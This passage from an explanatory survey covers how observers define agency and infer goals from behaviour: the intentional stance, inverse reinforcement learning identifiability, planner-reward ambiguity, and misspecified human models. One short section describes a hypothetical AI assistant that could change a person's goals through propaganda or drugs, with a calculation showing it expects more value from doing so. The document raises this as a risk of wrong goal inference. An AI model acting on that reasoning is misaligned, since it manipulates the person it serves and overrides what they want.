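Velocity is relative to a frame but needs no observer, so it does not fit neatly into either category. The same is true of whether a goal would shorten the description of some behaviour. A claim can even mention an observer without being subjective. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore consider a theory on which Smith's statement "John believes that it's raining" means that John is in a state that would normally cause Smith to say that it is raining. They reject the theory for other reasons, but note that there would still be a fact about whether John was in that state.

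Searle's distinction is more of a problem for accounts that require an actual observer. They face the regress that Barandiaran and colleagues wanted to avoid, in which every observer needs another observer to count as an agent. Samengo accepts that observing goals is itself goal-directed behaviour, and admits to having no finished account of people observing themselves. Slors (2015), in *Two Improvements to the Intentional Stance Theory*, objects that Dennett cannot explain without circularity what it means to adopt the intentional stance. People who ascribe beliefs and desires must already have those concepts, and a theory of the stance needs to explain where the concepts came from.

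According to Slors, Dennett rejects the division between original intentionality and a second-rate kind that depends on ascription. (Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief can be about the weather.) Dennett thinks all intentionality is ascribed, including the observer's own. *Real Patterns* suggests how this can avoid a regress. The observer is an agent because the intentional stance would work on her too, whether or not anyone tries it. Dennett says a pattern must be something an observer could recognise, but this requires only a possible observer.

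This seems to answer the regress objection, though it does not explain how anyone came to have the concept of a belief. Slors favours a proposal by Daniel Hutto and Glenda Satne, which starts from something simpler than belief, such as a frog's readiness to catch flies. Natural selection produces this directedness without anyone ascribing it, and cultural practices later give people the concepts to ascribe beliefs. The resulting theory is partly intrinsic. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) also adopts an alternative to the intentional stance, in which laws specific to the agent as a whole allow it to initiate actions.

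Fodor and Lepore suspect another circularity in Dennett's argument. Dennett uses evolution to support his claim that creatures mostly believe truths, but he also says that describing what evolution selected for means taking the intentional stance towards "Mother Nature". They reply that taking a stance cannot create facts, just as telling a story in which a Tree Fairy protects the soil from Father Erosion does not affect whether preventing erosion is a function of forests. The criterion in *Real Patterns* is consistent with this, because adopting a stance helps an observer find a pattern but does not create it.

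### Four systems compared

The table applies the definitions to a dropped stone, a thermostat, a trained Go network that can no longer learn, and a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The original sources do not discuss every case, so some of the verdicts are extrapolations.

| Definition | Stone | Thermostat | Frozen Go network | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The intentional stance predicts it well (Dennett) | Adds nothing to physics | Works, but an engineer can do without it | Works well | Works |
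| A goal explains it better than a device does (Orseau and colleagues) | Device | Borderline | Agent | Unclear |
| Some goal and beliefs fit it (McGregor and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It would adapt if its actions had different effects (Kenton and colleagues) | No | Only together with its designers | Only together with its training process | Probably only together with evolution |
| A goal predicts its choices better than chance (MacDermott and colleagues) | No, if it has no alternatives | Yes, for a comfortable room | Yes, for winning | Yes, for reaching sugar |
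| It maintains itself (Barandiaran and colleagues) | No | No | No | Yes |
| It needs information to persist (Kolchinsky and Wolpert) | Hardly | Hardly | Hardly | To some degree |
| Selection gave it a function (Millikan, Dretske, Papineau) | No | Only its designers' purpose | Depends on whether training counts | Yes |
| It searches for the best option (Hubinger and colleagues) | No | No | Only if its layers carry out a search | Probably not |

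Some of these definitions give almost opposite verdicts on the network and the bacterium, but people who use different definitions can still agree that the network plays well, has stopped learning, and does not fall apart when it loses a game. The definitions differ over which of these facts matter. A Go player who wants to anticipate the network's next move has reason to use a definition based on prediction. An engineer who plans to change the rules of the game needs to know whether the network would adapt, which is what Kenton and colleagues ask.

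For the thermostat, much of the disagreement comes from whether its designers count as part of the system.

Orseau and colleagues' definition leaves it unclear whether the bacterium is an agent, because a short rule, to change direction less often when sugar is increasing, may describe its swimming just as well as a goal does. Under Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, a simple mechanism does not rule out agency.

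The definitions agree most closely on the stone, which nearly all of them exclude from agency. McGregor and colleagues' theory is the exception because it concerns only "as-if" agency. A modeller could also make the stone score highly on MacDermott and colleagues' measure by listing "left", "right" and "down" as the stone's options and noting that it always picks the one that leads to the ground. But the stone could not have gone left or right, so there is no good reason to use that frame.

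## Why the same behaviour fits many goals

An observer who has decided that a system is an agent still has to work out its goal. Even if the observer knew the system's whole policy, meaning what it would do in every situation, many different goals would still fit, and watching it for longer wouldn't rule any of them out. How many goals fit depends on what else the observer knows, such as what the system believes, what its actions lead to and how good it is at getting what it wants.

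### Neither goal nor beliefs known

Someone who carries an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sunshine and want shade. An observer can't infer the person's goal without knowing their belief, or their belief without knowing their goal. McGregor and colleagues therefore attribute both at once. They imagine the environment that the system supposedly believes it is in, which provides its sensor readings and responds to its actions. At each step, this environment may also produce a "success", which the system may be unable to detect. The system's supposed goal is to make at least one success as likely as possible. If no other policy would do this better than the system's own in the imagined environment, the observer may attribute that goal and those beliefs to the system.

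McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) proved in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that every deterministic policy (one that never chooses at random) is the only optimal policy for some imaginary environment of this kind.

The proof shows how to build the environment. For a thermostat that turns the heat on after the reading "cold" and off after the reading "warm", the imaginary environment sends the two readings at random, with equal probability. Any system placed in it has a 3/4 chance of success at each step, as long as it has always done what this thermostat would do. After a single departure, success becomes impossible. The real thermostat always follows its own policy, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1.

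Now suppose that another thermostat is identical, except that it does the wrong thing if its first two readings are both "cold". It fails if it gets those readings and has no success in the first three steps. The probability of this is

1/2 × 1/2 × (1/4)³ = 1/256

so this thermostat succeeds with probability 255/256 and is not optimal. Any other departure from the original policy, however rare, also lowers the chance of success. In effect, the observer attributes to the thermostat the belief that it must act exactly as it does or lose all hope. The same recipe works for a vending machine or a stopped clock.

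A policy that involves chance normally can't be the only optimal one. If a system flips a coin between two actions, then always choosing one of them must do at least as well. McGregor and colleagues found an exception for systems with limited memory, which they illustrate with the well-known puzzle of an absent-minded driver who wants to leave a motorway at the second exit but can't remember whether any exits have gone by. Always turning takes the driver off at the first exit, and never turning misses both. Turning with probability 1/2 at each exit gives a 1/4 chance of taking the second, and no other policy without memory does as well.

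The theorem is a problem for anyone who hopes to detect agents by checking whether their behaviour is optimal for something. Every policy passes that test, even one that involves chance, because an observer can always imagine an environment in which success is equally likely whatever the system does. A stricter test would require the behaviour to be the only optimal one, but without limits on memory, passing it shows only that the behaviour is deterministic. McGregor and colleagues call the result "in a sense" a no-go theorem, and say it poses a challenge for approaches like that of Orseau and colleagues. Orseau and colleagues can reply that they asked whether the goals on one list explain the behaviour better than the devices on another, not whether some goal fits. Their list of goals, the four balloons, did not include one like "do exactly this or be doomed". That seems a fair defence,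 but it means that their conclusions depend heavily on what the lists contain.

Requiring the system's beliefs to stay consistent over time does not exclude the strange attributions either. McGregor and colleagues proved that if an attribution fits a system now, then updating it by a version of Bayes' rule gives one that fits the system's later behaviour. Their rule is unusual in that the system acts as if it has not yet succeeded. Similarly, a sailor whose radio can send but not receive should plan a second distress call as if nobody heard the first, because if somebody did, the second makes no difference.

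McGregor and colleagues doubt that it would ever be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying the agent believes it must do exactly what it does. They acknowledge that their theory cannot rank one attribution above another.

### Known surroundings and optimal behaviour

In most work on inverse reinforcement learning, the observer knows the environment and assumes that the system acts optimally or nearly so. Suppose that a mouse lives in a kitchen and a hall, and at each step it can stay where it is or change rooms. It always stays in the kitchen, and goes straight back if somebody puts it in the hall. Spending one step in the hall would cost it R(kitchen) − R(hall), so its behaviour is optimal exactly when

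R(kitchen) ≥ R(hall)

and the observer learns nothing else. The rewards could be 1 and 0, or 100 and −3. They could also both be 0, because a mouse that cares about nothing loses nothing by staying in the kitchen.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the set of all reward functions that fit a given policy. A reward function fits if, in every state, the policy's action is worth at least as much as taking any other action once and then returning to the policy. For a known environment, these conditions are linear inequalities in the rewards. Setting every reward to zero satisfies them for any policy in any environment.

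To choose among the reward functions that fit, Ng and Russell looked for one under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin, and they penalised large rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that the aim is to find a reward function that separates good policies from bad ones. The rule is sensible for an engineer who wants a robot to copy an expert, but the mouse's behaviour gives no reason to think that its actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin under its real rewards.

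Some of the ambiguity is harmless because it concerns only the scale on which rewards are measured. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of four states with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The second set is the first with 1 subtracted from every reward and the result divided by 3.

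Another change, called **potential shaping**, is harder to spot. The observer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and a mouse is at the start of a corridor of three squares, with cheese at the far end. The middle square has a potential of 5 and the others have a potential of 0. Stepping into the middle square now earns the mouse an extra 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Stepping out of it costs 5, which is worth 4.5 after one step of discounting. If the mouse stays there instead, it loses 0.5 at every step, and losing 0.5 a step for ever is also worth 4.5. The extra reward cancels whatever the mouse does. An observer therefore cannot tell whether the mouse loves entering the middle square and hates leaving it, or has no feelings about the square at all.

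The same cancellation happens on every path. Every potential except the starting state's is added once and subtracted once, so only the starting state's potential remains. The mouse cannot change where it started, so this term is the same for every path and doesn't affect which path is best.

### What other environments reveal

An observer who can change the environment can remove some of the ambiguity. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square called x. It may like only x, or it may also like another square, y, a little less and pass through y whenever this doesn't lengthen the journey. Rearranging the walls can show which explanation is right. In their last maze, the agent goes to y if x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. If the discount factor γ is 0.8 and the agent stays where it arrives, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷,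 or about a fifth, as much as x.

Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter with complete control over the effects of each action could recover the rewards as precisely as they liked, apart from the units and the zero point. Suppose a mouse can end up with cheese, bread or nothing. The experimenter first offers it direct choices and learns that it likes cheese best and nothing least. The experimenter then offers a choice between certain bread and a gamble with a 50% chance of cheese and otherwise nothing. If the mouse prefers the bread, the experimenter raises the chance of cheese to 75%, and keeps halving the range in this way. A mouse that is indifferent when the chance is 70% values bread at 0.7, on a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for cheese. Ten rounds determine this value to within about 0.001. One environment can contain a test for every state, so the number of environments needed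 grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

Nobody has that much control over a real animal. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a maze of 10 by 10 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. After seeing the agent's policy in a single maze, even the best method they tried was off by more than 5, on average, for the square it got most wrong. Choosing further mazes to rule out as many remaining reward functions as possible was an effective way to identify the rewards.

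Even unlimited experiments would not rule out the zero reward, because an indifferent mouse could happen to behave like any other mouse. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to identify rewards only for agents that care about something.

Oddly, a mouse that makes mistakes can reveal more than a perfect one. A perfect mouse shows which action is best, but a Boltzmann-rational mouse also shows by how much. If it takes one action 71% of the time and another 26% of the time, and β is 1, then the values of the two actions differ by ln(0.71/0.26), or about 1. The observer still does not learn how good it is to be in each state. If the mouse allows for its own later randomness, the reward functions that fit its policy π are those of the form

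R(s, a) = (1/β) × ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × (expected V of the next state)

where V can be any set of numbers, one for each state. Changing V is another case of potential shaping. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) accordingly counts as many degrees of freedom as there are states when the observer has only one expert to learn from.

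A second environment reduces this freedom, because the same R must satisfy the formula there as well. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) showed that two sufficiently different environments, or two different discount factors, can determine the rewards up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes when this fails. The ambiguity remains if the observer can shape the rewards with one potential in the first environment and another in the second, and get the same new reward function both times. For example, the observer learns nothing more about the rewards from a second maze identical to the first.

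These results also depend on what the rewards depend on. Amin and Singh consider only rewards for states, and the formula above covers rewards for states and actions. In the corridor, the extra reward depended on both the square the mouse left and the square it entered. Potential-based rewards like this one cancel in every environment with the same discount factor, so the observer could not detect them by rearranging the maze.

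### Unknown competence

Each of these methods relies on the observer knowing how the system turns its goal into behaviour, whether perfectly or with a known pattern of mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could infer about a person without that knowledge.

One model describes a person by a reward function R and a **planner** p, the rule that turns R into a policy and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A planner-reward pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. The observer knows the environment and the whole policy, and wants to find the right pair.

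Suppose Tom never smokes at home and always smokes at the pub. This example has two states (home and pub) and two actions (smoking and not smoking), and the table gives five pairs that fit his behaviour perfectly.

| Explanation | Refrain at home | Smoke at home | Refrain at the pub | Smoke at the pub | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Produces this policy whatever the rewards are |
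| Perfectly rational | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Perfectly irrational | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Trying to quit | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | Takes the best action at home, smokes from habit at the pub |
| Longing to smoke | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | Takes the worst action at home, smokes from habit at the pub |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three pairs degenerate. An observer can construct them for any policy without understanding anything about the person. The indifferent pair puts the whole policy into the planner, and the perfectly rational pair puts it into the reward function, which rewards Tom for whatever he does. In the perfectly irrational pair, Tom hates everything he does and always picks the worst option.

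The fourth pair is the sort of explanation that a friend of Tom's might give. The fifth reverses both of its signs. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by

(−p)(R) = p(−R)

so that −p does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite. Applying −p to −R then gives p(R), which is the same policy as before. Every explanation of a person's behaviour therefore has a twin in which the person wants exactly the opposite.

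Any reward function is compatible with Tom's behaviour, since his planner might not depend on it. Watching him in more places would not rule out any of the five pairs. If he also refrains from smoking in hospital and smokes at weddings, an observer can extend all five to cover this.

Opposite goals can also fit the same action in less far-fetched cases. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and think Bob is unlikely to hold those cards. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and have inferred from his confidence that he does hold them. For this hand, the two reward functions are negatives of each other, and Alice is rational in both cases. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would normally reveal which goal she has, but Armstrong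 and Mindermann note that people who draw such conclusions are already making many assumptions about how others think.

The ambiguity matters most to someone who wants to help another person. A policy's **regret** is how far it falls short of the best possible policy, measured by the person's real reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues showing that, whatever policy a helper follows, its regret is at least half the largest possible regret for some reward function.

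Reversing the signs gives a short proof. Some reward function has the largest gap, M, between its best policy and its worst. If the helper's policy falls short of the best by x under this function, it falls short by M − x when the signs are reversed. The two shortfalls add up to M, so at least one of them is M/2 or more. For example, a friend who has to choose between hiding Tom's cigarettes and buying him more could toss a coin. The friend's average shortfall would then be half the maximum whichever goal Tom has, and any other odds would increase it for one of the two goals.

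### Why simplicity is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that observers cannot rule out ridiculous hypotheses, such as the perfectly irrational Tom, by preferring simpler explanations. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that writes out the planner and the reward function.

Running the planner in any compatible pair on its reward function produces the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The degenerate pairs are hardly any longer than that program. The perfectly rational pair, for example, consists of the policy, a line that gives a reward of 1 for following it, and a line that picks the action with the highest reward. Suppose that the shortest complete description of Tom's behaviour takes a billion bits, the extra lines take 100 bits, and the instruction to run a planner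 on a reward function takes another 100. The degenerate pair is then within 200 bits of the shortest possible pair.

Reversing both signs lengthens the explanation even less, since it adds only two minus signs. The explanations "trying to quit" and "longing to smoke" are therefore almost equally long, and a preference for short explanations barely distinguishes between them.

The last part of the argument is that a reasonable pair, one that fits human judgements about what is rational, is longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this, partly because a reasonable pair has to specify the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for various goods. A full account of these people would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for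 wine.

They also note that judgements of rationality differ between cultures, between people in the same culture, and within one person from one occasion to the next. A description of what Tom really wants would therefore include information about whoever wrote it, which nobody could extract from Tom's behaviour. Philosophers have also looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success, but this is a weaker argument because a short program can be very hard to find.

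The conjecture may well be true of people, but it is probably false for some machines. The shortest description of a chess program's policy might be a search procedure together with the goal of winning, in which case the sensible pair would be about as short as any pair could be. Simplicity would still favour the sensible pair only slightly, because the degenerate pairs would be only a little longer, and so would the pair in which the program tries to lose and searches for the worst way to do it.

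Armstrong and Mindermann call some of their results "semi-formal" because they depend on the programming language. In a language designed so that the symbol 0 stands for the reasonable pair, that pair is the simplest. To exclude such languages, they consider only those that can express operations like "reward the policy for what it does" in a few bits, but how few is a matter of intuition. The choice of language could determine which pair is simplest in the chess case, because the lengths of the sensible pair, its twin and the degenerate pairs may differ by no more than a change of language would add or remove.

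Accounting for running time does not solve the problem. The indifferent pair runs as fast as the policy. The perfectly rational pair seems slower, because it has to run the policy once for every action it compares. But if a planner can read the program that computes the rewards, it can detect that the program simply encodes the policy, and run the policy only once.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes the three degenerate pairs, but an observer could use the indifferent pair in some states and the perfectly rational pair in the others, and so divide the complexity between the two in any proportion.

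### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People constantly judge what others want and how rational they are, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share further assumptions, called normative assumptions, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Suppose Tom throws away his cigarettes every Sunday and tells his friends he wishes he had stayed at home. Most people would conclude that he wants to quit, because they assume that people's regrets usually reflect their goals. But what Tom says is also part of his policy, and it fits a longing to smoke if his planner makes him say the opposite of what he wants.

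Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions of this kind will be enough for an observer to infer the rest from data. They also warn that a wrong assumption can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

Vanessa Kosoy is more optimistic about what behaviour can reveal. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) acknowledges that any policy is optimal for a goal that rewards following exactly that policy, but Kosoy disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann that this makes it essentially impossible to infer a goal from behaviour. Kosoy's proposal gives a goal U of length ℓ(U) a weight of

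2^(−ℓ(U)) / (probability that a random policy serves U at least as well as the system does)

so a goal gets a high weight if it is short and a random policy would rarely serve it as well.

Suppose a mouse makes 20 choices between left and right, and finds the cheese every time. If "get the cheese" takes 10 bits to describe, its weight is 2^(−10) × 2^20 = 2^10, or about 1,000. The opposite goal, "avoid the cheese", might also take 10 bits. But every policy avoids the cheese at least as well as this mouse does, so the weight of that goal is only 2^(−10), about a million times lower. The zero reward gets a weight below 1 for the same reason. A goal that lists the mouse's 20 turns is as hard to satisfy by luck as "get the cheese", but if the turns follow no pattern, the list takes about 20 bits to describe, so its weight is only about 1.

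If a random policy is equally likely to produce every sequence of actions, the goal of doing whatever a particular brain would do eventually gets an enormous weight. That is because the description of the brain has a fixed length, while the probability of matching its behaviour by luck falls with every choice it makes. Making policies with short programs more likely fixes this. The probability of drawing the brain's own policy then never falls below a fixed level, so any weight the contrived goal gains from being hard to achieve by luck is at most what it loses for the length of its description.

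This rule deals with all three degenerate pairs and with reversed signs, which simplicity alone could not do. But it assumes that a system serves its own goals better than chance, which is itself a normative assumption about planners. This assumption is mild and usually true, but it can fail for people like Tom. If he spends half his evenings at the pub, he serves the goal of not smoking no better than chance, but he perfectly serves the goal of smoking only at the pub. The rule would probably favour the second goal even if he were sincerely trying to quit. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly criticise economists who infer preferences from choices, because failing to reach a goal doesn't show that someone wanted to fail.

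### Predicting without knowing the goal

All five explanations of Tom predict that he will smoke at the pub tonight, so someone who only wants to know whether to sit next to him does not need to choose between them. MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness by how well a goal predicts a system's choices, so a system can still count as goal-directed when several goals score highly.

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) write in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that much of the early work on inverse reinforcement learning aimed to mimic optimal behaviour in the environments given, not to generalise to new tasks. Amin and Singh call predicting or imitating an agent's behaviour "a perfectly reasonable objective", but say that people may also want the reward function itself, to understand the agent or to use its goal in a new setting. If an observer has seen only part of a policy, two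 goals that have called for the same behaviour so far may call for different behaviour in new conditions.

Kosoy once conjectured that the remaining ambiguity would do little harm for highly intelligent systems. Under the conjecture, if two goals both scored highly for such a system, a policy that was best for one would also be nearly best for the other, so a helper could pick either goal. Kosoy later thought that the formal version was false, but that another version might work.

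The ambiguity does matter to someone who wants to help Tom. A prediction of his behaviour uses both the planner and the reward function, so an error in one can cancel an error in the other, but a friend who wants to give Tom what he wants uses only the reward function. A friend who thinks he is trying to quit smoking will suggest meeting at a café, while one who thinks he longs to smoke will suggest the pub.

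The difference also determines whether someone counts as having been manipulated. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI assistant that could change what a person pursues, for example by propaganda or drugs. Afterwards, the person behaves just like someone who rationally pursues the new goal, but also just like someone who still has the old goal and can no longer act on it. The assistant cannot distinguish these two possibilities by watching the person, so what it does depends on the probabilities it assigned to them beforehand.

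Suppose that serving the person's present goal is worth 10. The assistant could instead make them pursue something very easy to get, which would be worth 100 if it had really become their goal. If it had not, their life would be worth 9 by the standard of the old goal. An assistant that gives the first possibility a probability of only 5% would expect

0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 9 = 13.55

from changing the person, and 10 from leaving them alone.

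## How the observer's assumptions change the inferred goal

An observer can avoid most of this ambiguity by assuming a model of how people choose. For example, someone who assumes that Tom is Boltzmann-rational will conclude that he likes smoking at the pub. But a person or other system may not choose the way the observer assumes, a mismatch that researchers call **misspecification**. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a wrong model still gives a well-defined reward function, which need not be the agent's own.

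### A walk past the doughnut shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes Alice, who is looking for lunch. She ignores the nearest branch of a doughnut chain and walks towards a vegetarian café. On the way she comes to another branch of the chain and goes in.

One explanation is that Alice discounts the future hyperbolically, so that a reward at delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures her impatience. People who discount this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when day 30 comes. Someone with the usual discount factor γ, which shrinks a reward by the same proportion at every step, would never change their mind like this.

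Suppose the café is worth 10 to Alice, a doughnut is worth 4, and k is 1 per minute. The nearest doughnut shop is two minutes away, the one on her route is three minutes away, and the café is five. When she sets out, the café's discounted value is 10/6 = 1.67 and the nearest doughnut's is 4/3 = 1.33, so she heads for the café. At the door of the second doughnut shop, the doughnut's value is 4, while the café is still two minutes away and its discounted value is 10/3 = 3.33, so she now prefers the doughnut. Evans and colleagues call Alice "naive" because she doesn't foresee that her preference will change.

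Suppose two observers believe that Alice either values the café at 10 and doughnuts at 4, or the reverse. Both think these are equally likely and assume that she follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 3.

The first observer assumes that Alice doesn't discount at all. A doughnut lover would then find the two doughnut shops equally good, take the café road half the time, and almost certainly go into the shop there. A café lover would almost never go in, because she would get 6 fewer units of reward, and the probability of such a mistake is about e^(−18). This observer therefore puts the odds that Alice prefers doughnuts at about 33 million to 1.

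The second observer assumes that she is a naive hyperbolic discounter. The probability of each choice depends on the discounted values, which gives

P(walk | prefers café) = 1/(1 + e^(−1)) × 1/(1 + e^(−2)) = 0.73 × 0.88 = 0.64

P(walk | prefers doughnuts) = 1/(1 + e^(2.5)) × 1.00 = 0.08

and odds of about 8.5 to 1 that she prefers the café.

The second observer's inference depends on Alice having ignored the nearest doughnut shop. If the shop on her route were the only one, a doughnut lover would have walked the same way, and the odds would slightly favour doughnuts. The explanation also works only for a narrow range of tastes. If Alice valued the café less than twice as much as a doughnut, she would have done better to go to the nearest doughnut shop, and if she valued it more than three times as much, she would probably have resisted the second shop.

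Evans and colleagues also describe Beth, a "sophisticated" planner who has Alice's tastes but knows she will give in to temptation. Suppose that a six-minute route to the café avoids the second doughnut shop. When Beth sets out, the café is worth 10/7 = 1.43 to her, which is more than the nearest doughnut, so she takes the longer route. An observer who didn't consider temptation might infer that she likes walking.

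### How people explain the same walks

Evans and colleagues' program evaluates many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and error rates at once. They gave it three walks by the same person, who chose doughnuts twice and took the long route to the café once. The program calculated a 0.59 probability that the person preferred the café. A version that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the trip to the café only as random error.

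They then showed the walks to 50 people, and 54% thought the walker preferred the café. With so few people, that is indistinguishable from an even split. The result is still evidence against the rule that people want what they choose most often, since almost everyone following that rule would have said doughnuts. It doesn't show that the program was right, because nobody knows what an imaginary walker wants. Evans and colleagues say that researchers need a better standard than human judgement.

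In another experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew all about the restaurants and had chosen the café twice before. They rated temptation as the best explanation of walks like Alice's and Beth's. Other participants, who got no background and wrote their own explanations, more often mentioned a liking for a particular doughnut shop or false beliefs. For example, Alice might not have known that the nearest shop was open.

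### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes an observer can afford. Let f be the planner in the observer's model, and let g be the agent's real planner. If the agent's reward function is R*, the observer sees the policy g(R*), and looks for a reward function R_h that satisfies

f(R_h) = g(R*)

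The model is robust to the mistake if every R_h that the observer could find this way is close enough to R*. Skalse and Abate tried two standards of closeness. The stricter one requires R_h to rank all policies in the same order as R*, and the looser one requires only that R_h and R* have the same best policies.

If an observer assumes that an agent is Boltzmann-rational, getting β wrong is harmless even by the strict standard, because it changes only the scale of the inferred rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this fact. Skalse and Abate proved that no other mistake in the model is harmless by the strict standard.

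Under the looser standard, the agent need not be Boltzmann-rational, as long as it takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If the agent is epsilon-greedy, for example, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will identify the best action but wrongly infer that all the others are equally good. Alice does not meet even the looser standard, because at the door of the doughnut shop she usually takes the option that is worth less to her overall.

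An observer who assumes that the agent always acts optimally has no guarantee under any misspecification.

### Small errors in the discount factor

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced these yes-or-no standards with a distance d between reward functions. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and close to 0.5 for most pairs.

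Write b_γ for the Boltzmann-rational model with discount factor γ. Their theorem implies that if γ₁ and γ₂ differ, and the agent's actions make some difference to what happens next, then for every ε below 0.5 there are reward functions R₁ and R₂ with

b_γ₁(R₁) = b_γ₂(R₂)  but  d(R₁, R₂) > ε

An agent with discount factor γ₂ and reward function R₂ can behave in a way that leads an observer who assumes γ₁ to infer R₁, a reward function about as far from R₂ as one picked at random. This is true however close γ₁ and γ₂ are.

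A small example shows why. Suppose that a person can go straight home, which is worth 0, or make a stop that brings one reward now and another at the next step. The person's discount factor is 0.9, and the stop costs 17 now and pays 20 later:

−17 + 0.9 × 20 = 1

An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.8 could explain exactly the same behaviour by a stop that pays 17 now and costs 20 later:

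17 − 0.8 × 20 = 1

The observer has mistaken an investor for a borrower. If the observer had assumed 0.89, the same mistake would have needed bigger rewards, such as 179 and 200. The theorem is therefore a worst-case result that depends on large rewards that almost cancel. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that an observer might avoid this mistake by ruling out such reward functions in advance, as long as this doesn't also rule out the true one.

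They proved a similar theorem for errors about the environment. For example, a mouse on an icy floor tries to step right and lands on the square straight ahead or on either diagonal, with equal probability. The step's average reward is 1 if the square straight ahead is worth 3 and the diagonals 0, but also if the square straight ahead is worth −3 and each diagonal 3. An observer who doesn't know about the ice will see the mouse step right and conclude that it likes the square straight ahead, even though the mouse may hate that square.

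Knowing that someone discounts hyperbolically is not enough to infer their goal from their behaviour either. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of buying a gym membership, with a reward of −1, then exercising, with a reward of −16, and then receiving benefits worth 30. If a reward t steps away is divided by 1 + t, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, but once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. A resolute person joins and exercises, a naive one joins and goes home, and a sophisticated one never joins, even though all three have the same rewards and discount the future in the same way.

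Skalse and Abate also proved that an observer with the right model and unlimited data may still be unable to work out what would be best for the person under a different discount function. That matters to a friend who wants to help Alice get what she values most overall, regardless of when she gets it. Evans and colleagues could work out what Alice valued most because they assumed that only the restaurants mattered to her, which excludes many of the reward functions that Skalse and Abate allow.

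### Evidence that errors can stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They found that when actions can vary continuously, a tiny bias can produce an enormous error in the inferred reward, but only if it affects exactly the actions that the observer happened to record, which real biases are unlikely to do.

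Their main theorem describes a reward function by some numbers θ. If θ* is the true value and θ_h the inferred one, then

average of ‖θ_h − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the average divergence between the person's real choices and the observer's model of them, and c measures how sharply the probabilities of the choices depend on θ. Halving D therefore halves the bound. The theorem assumes that the data single out one best θ, and that changing θ affects choices in a regular way. Roughly, if making chocolate more rewarding has already made someone less likely to choose vanilla, making it more rewarding still can't bring them back to vanilla.

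Hong and colleagues also derived a limit on the divergence D for an error in the discount factor, but it can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, the limit is 50. A model that assigned equal probability to the five actions would have a divergence of at most 1.6, so their experiments are more informative than the formula.

In one experiment, a simulated person in a gridworld could take a reward of 1 at a waypoint or cross dangerous ground to a goal of unknown value. Some of these simulated people underestimated how often they would slip, and others gave too little weight to future rewards. In another experiment, ten real people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. They often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The observer had to infer the pad's position from a program that imitated their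 play. In both experiments, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the observer's model of the person became more accurate, and small errors in the model never led to very large errors in the inferred reward.

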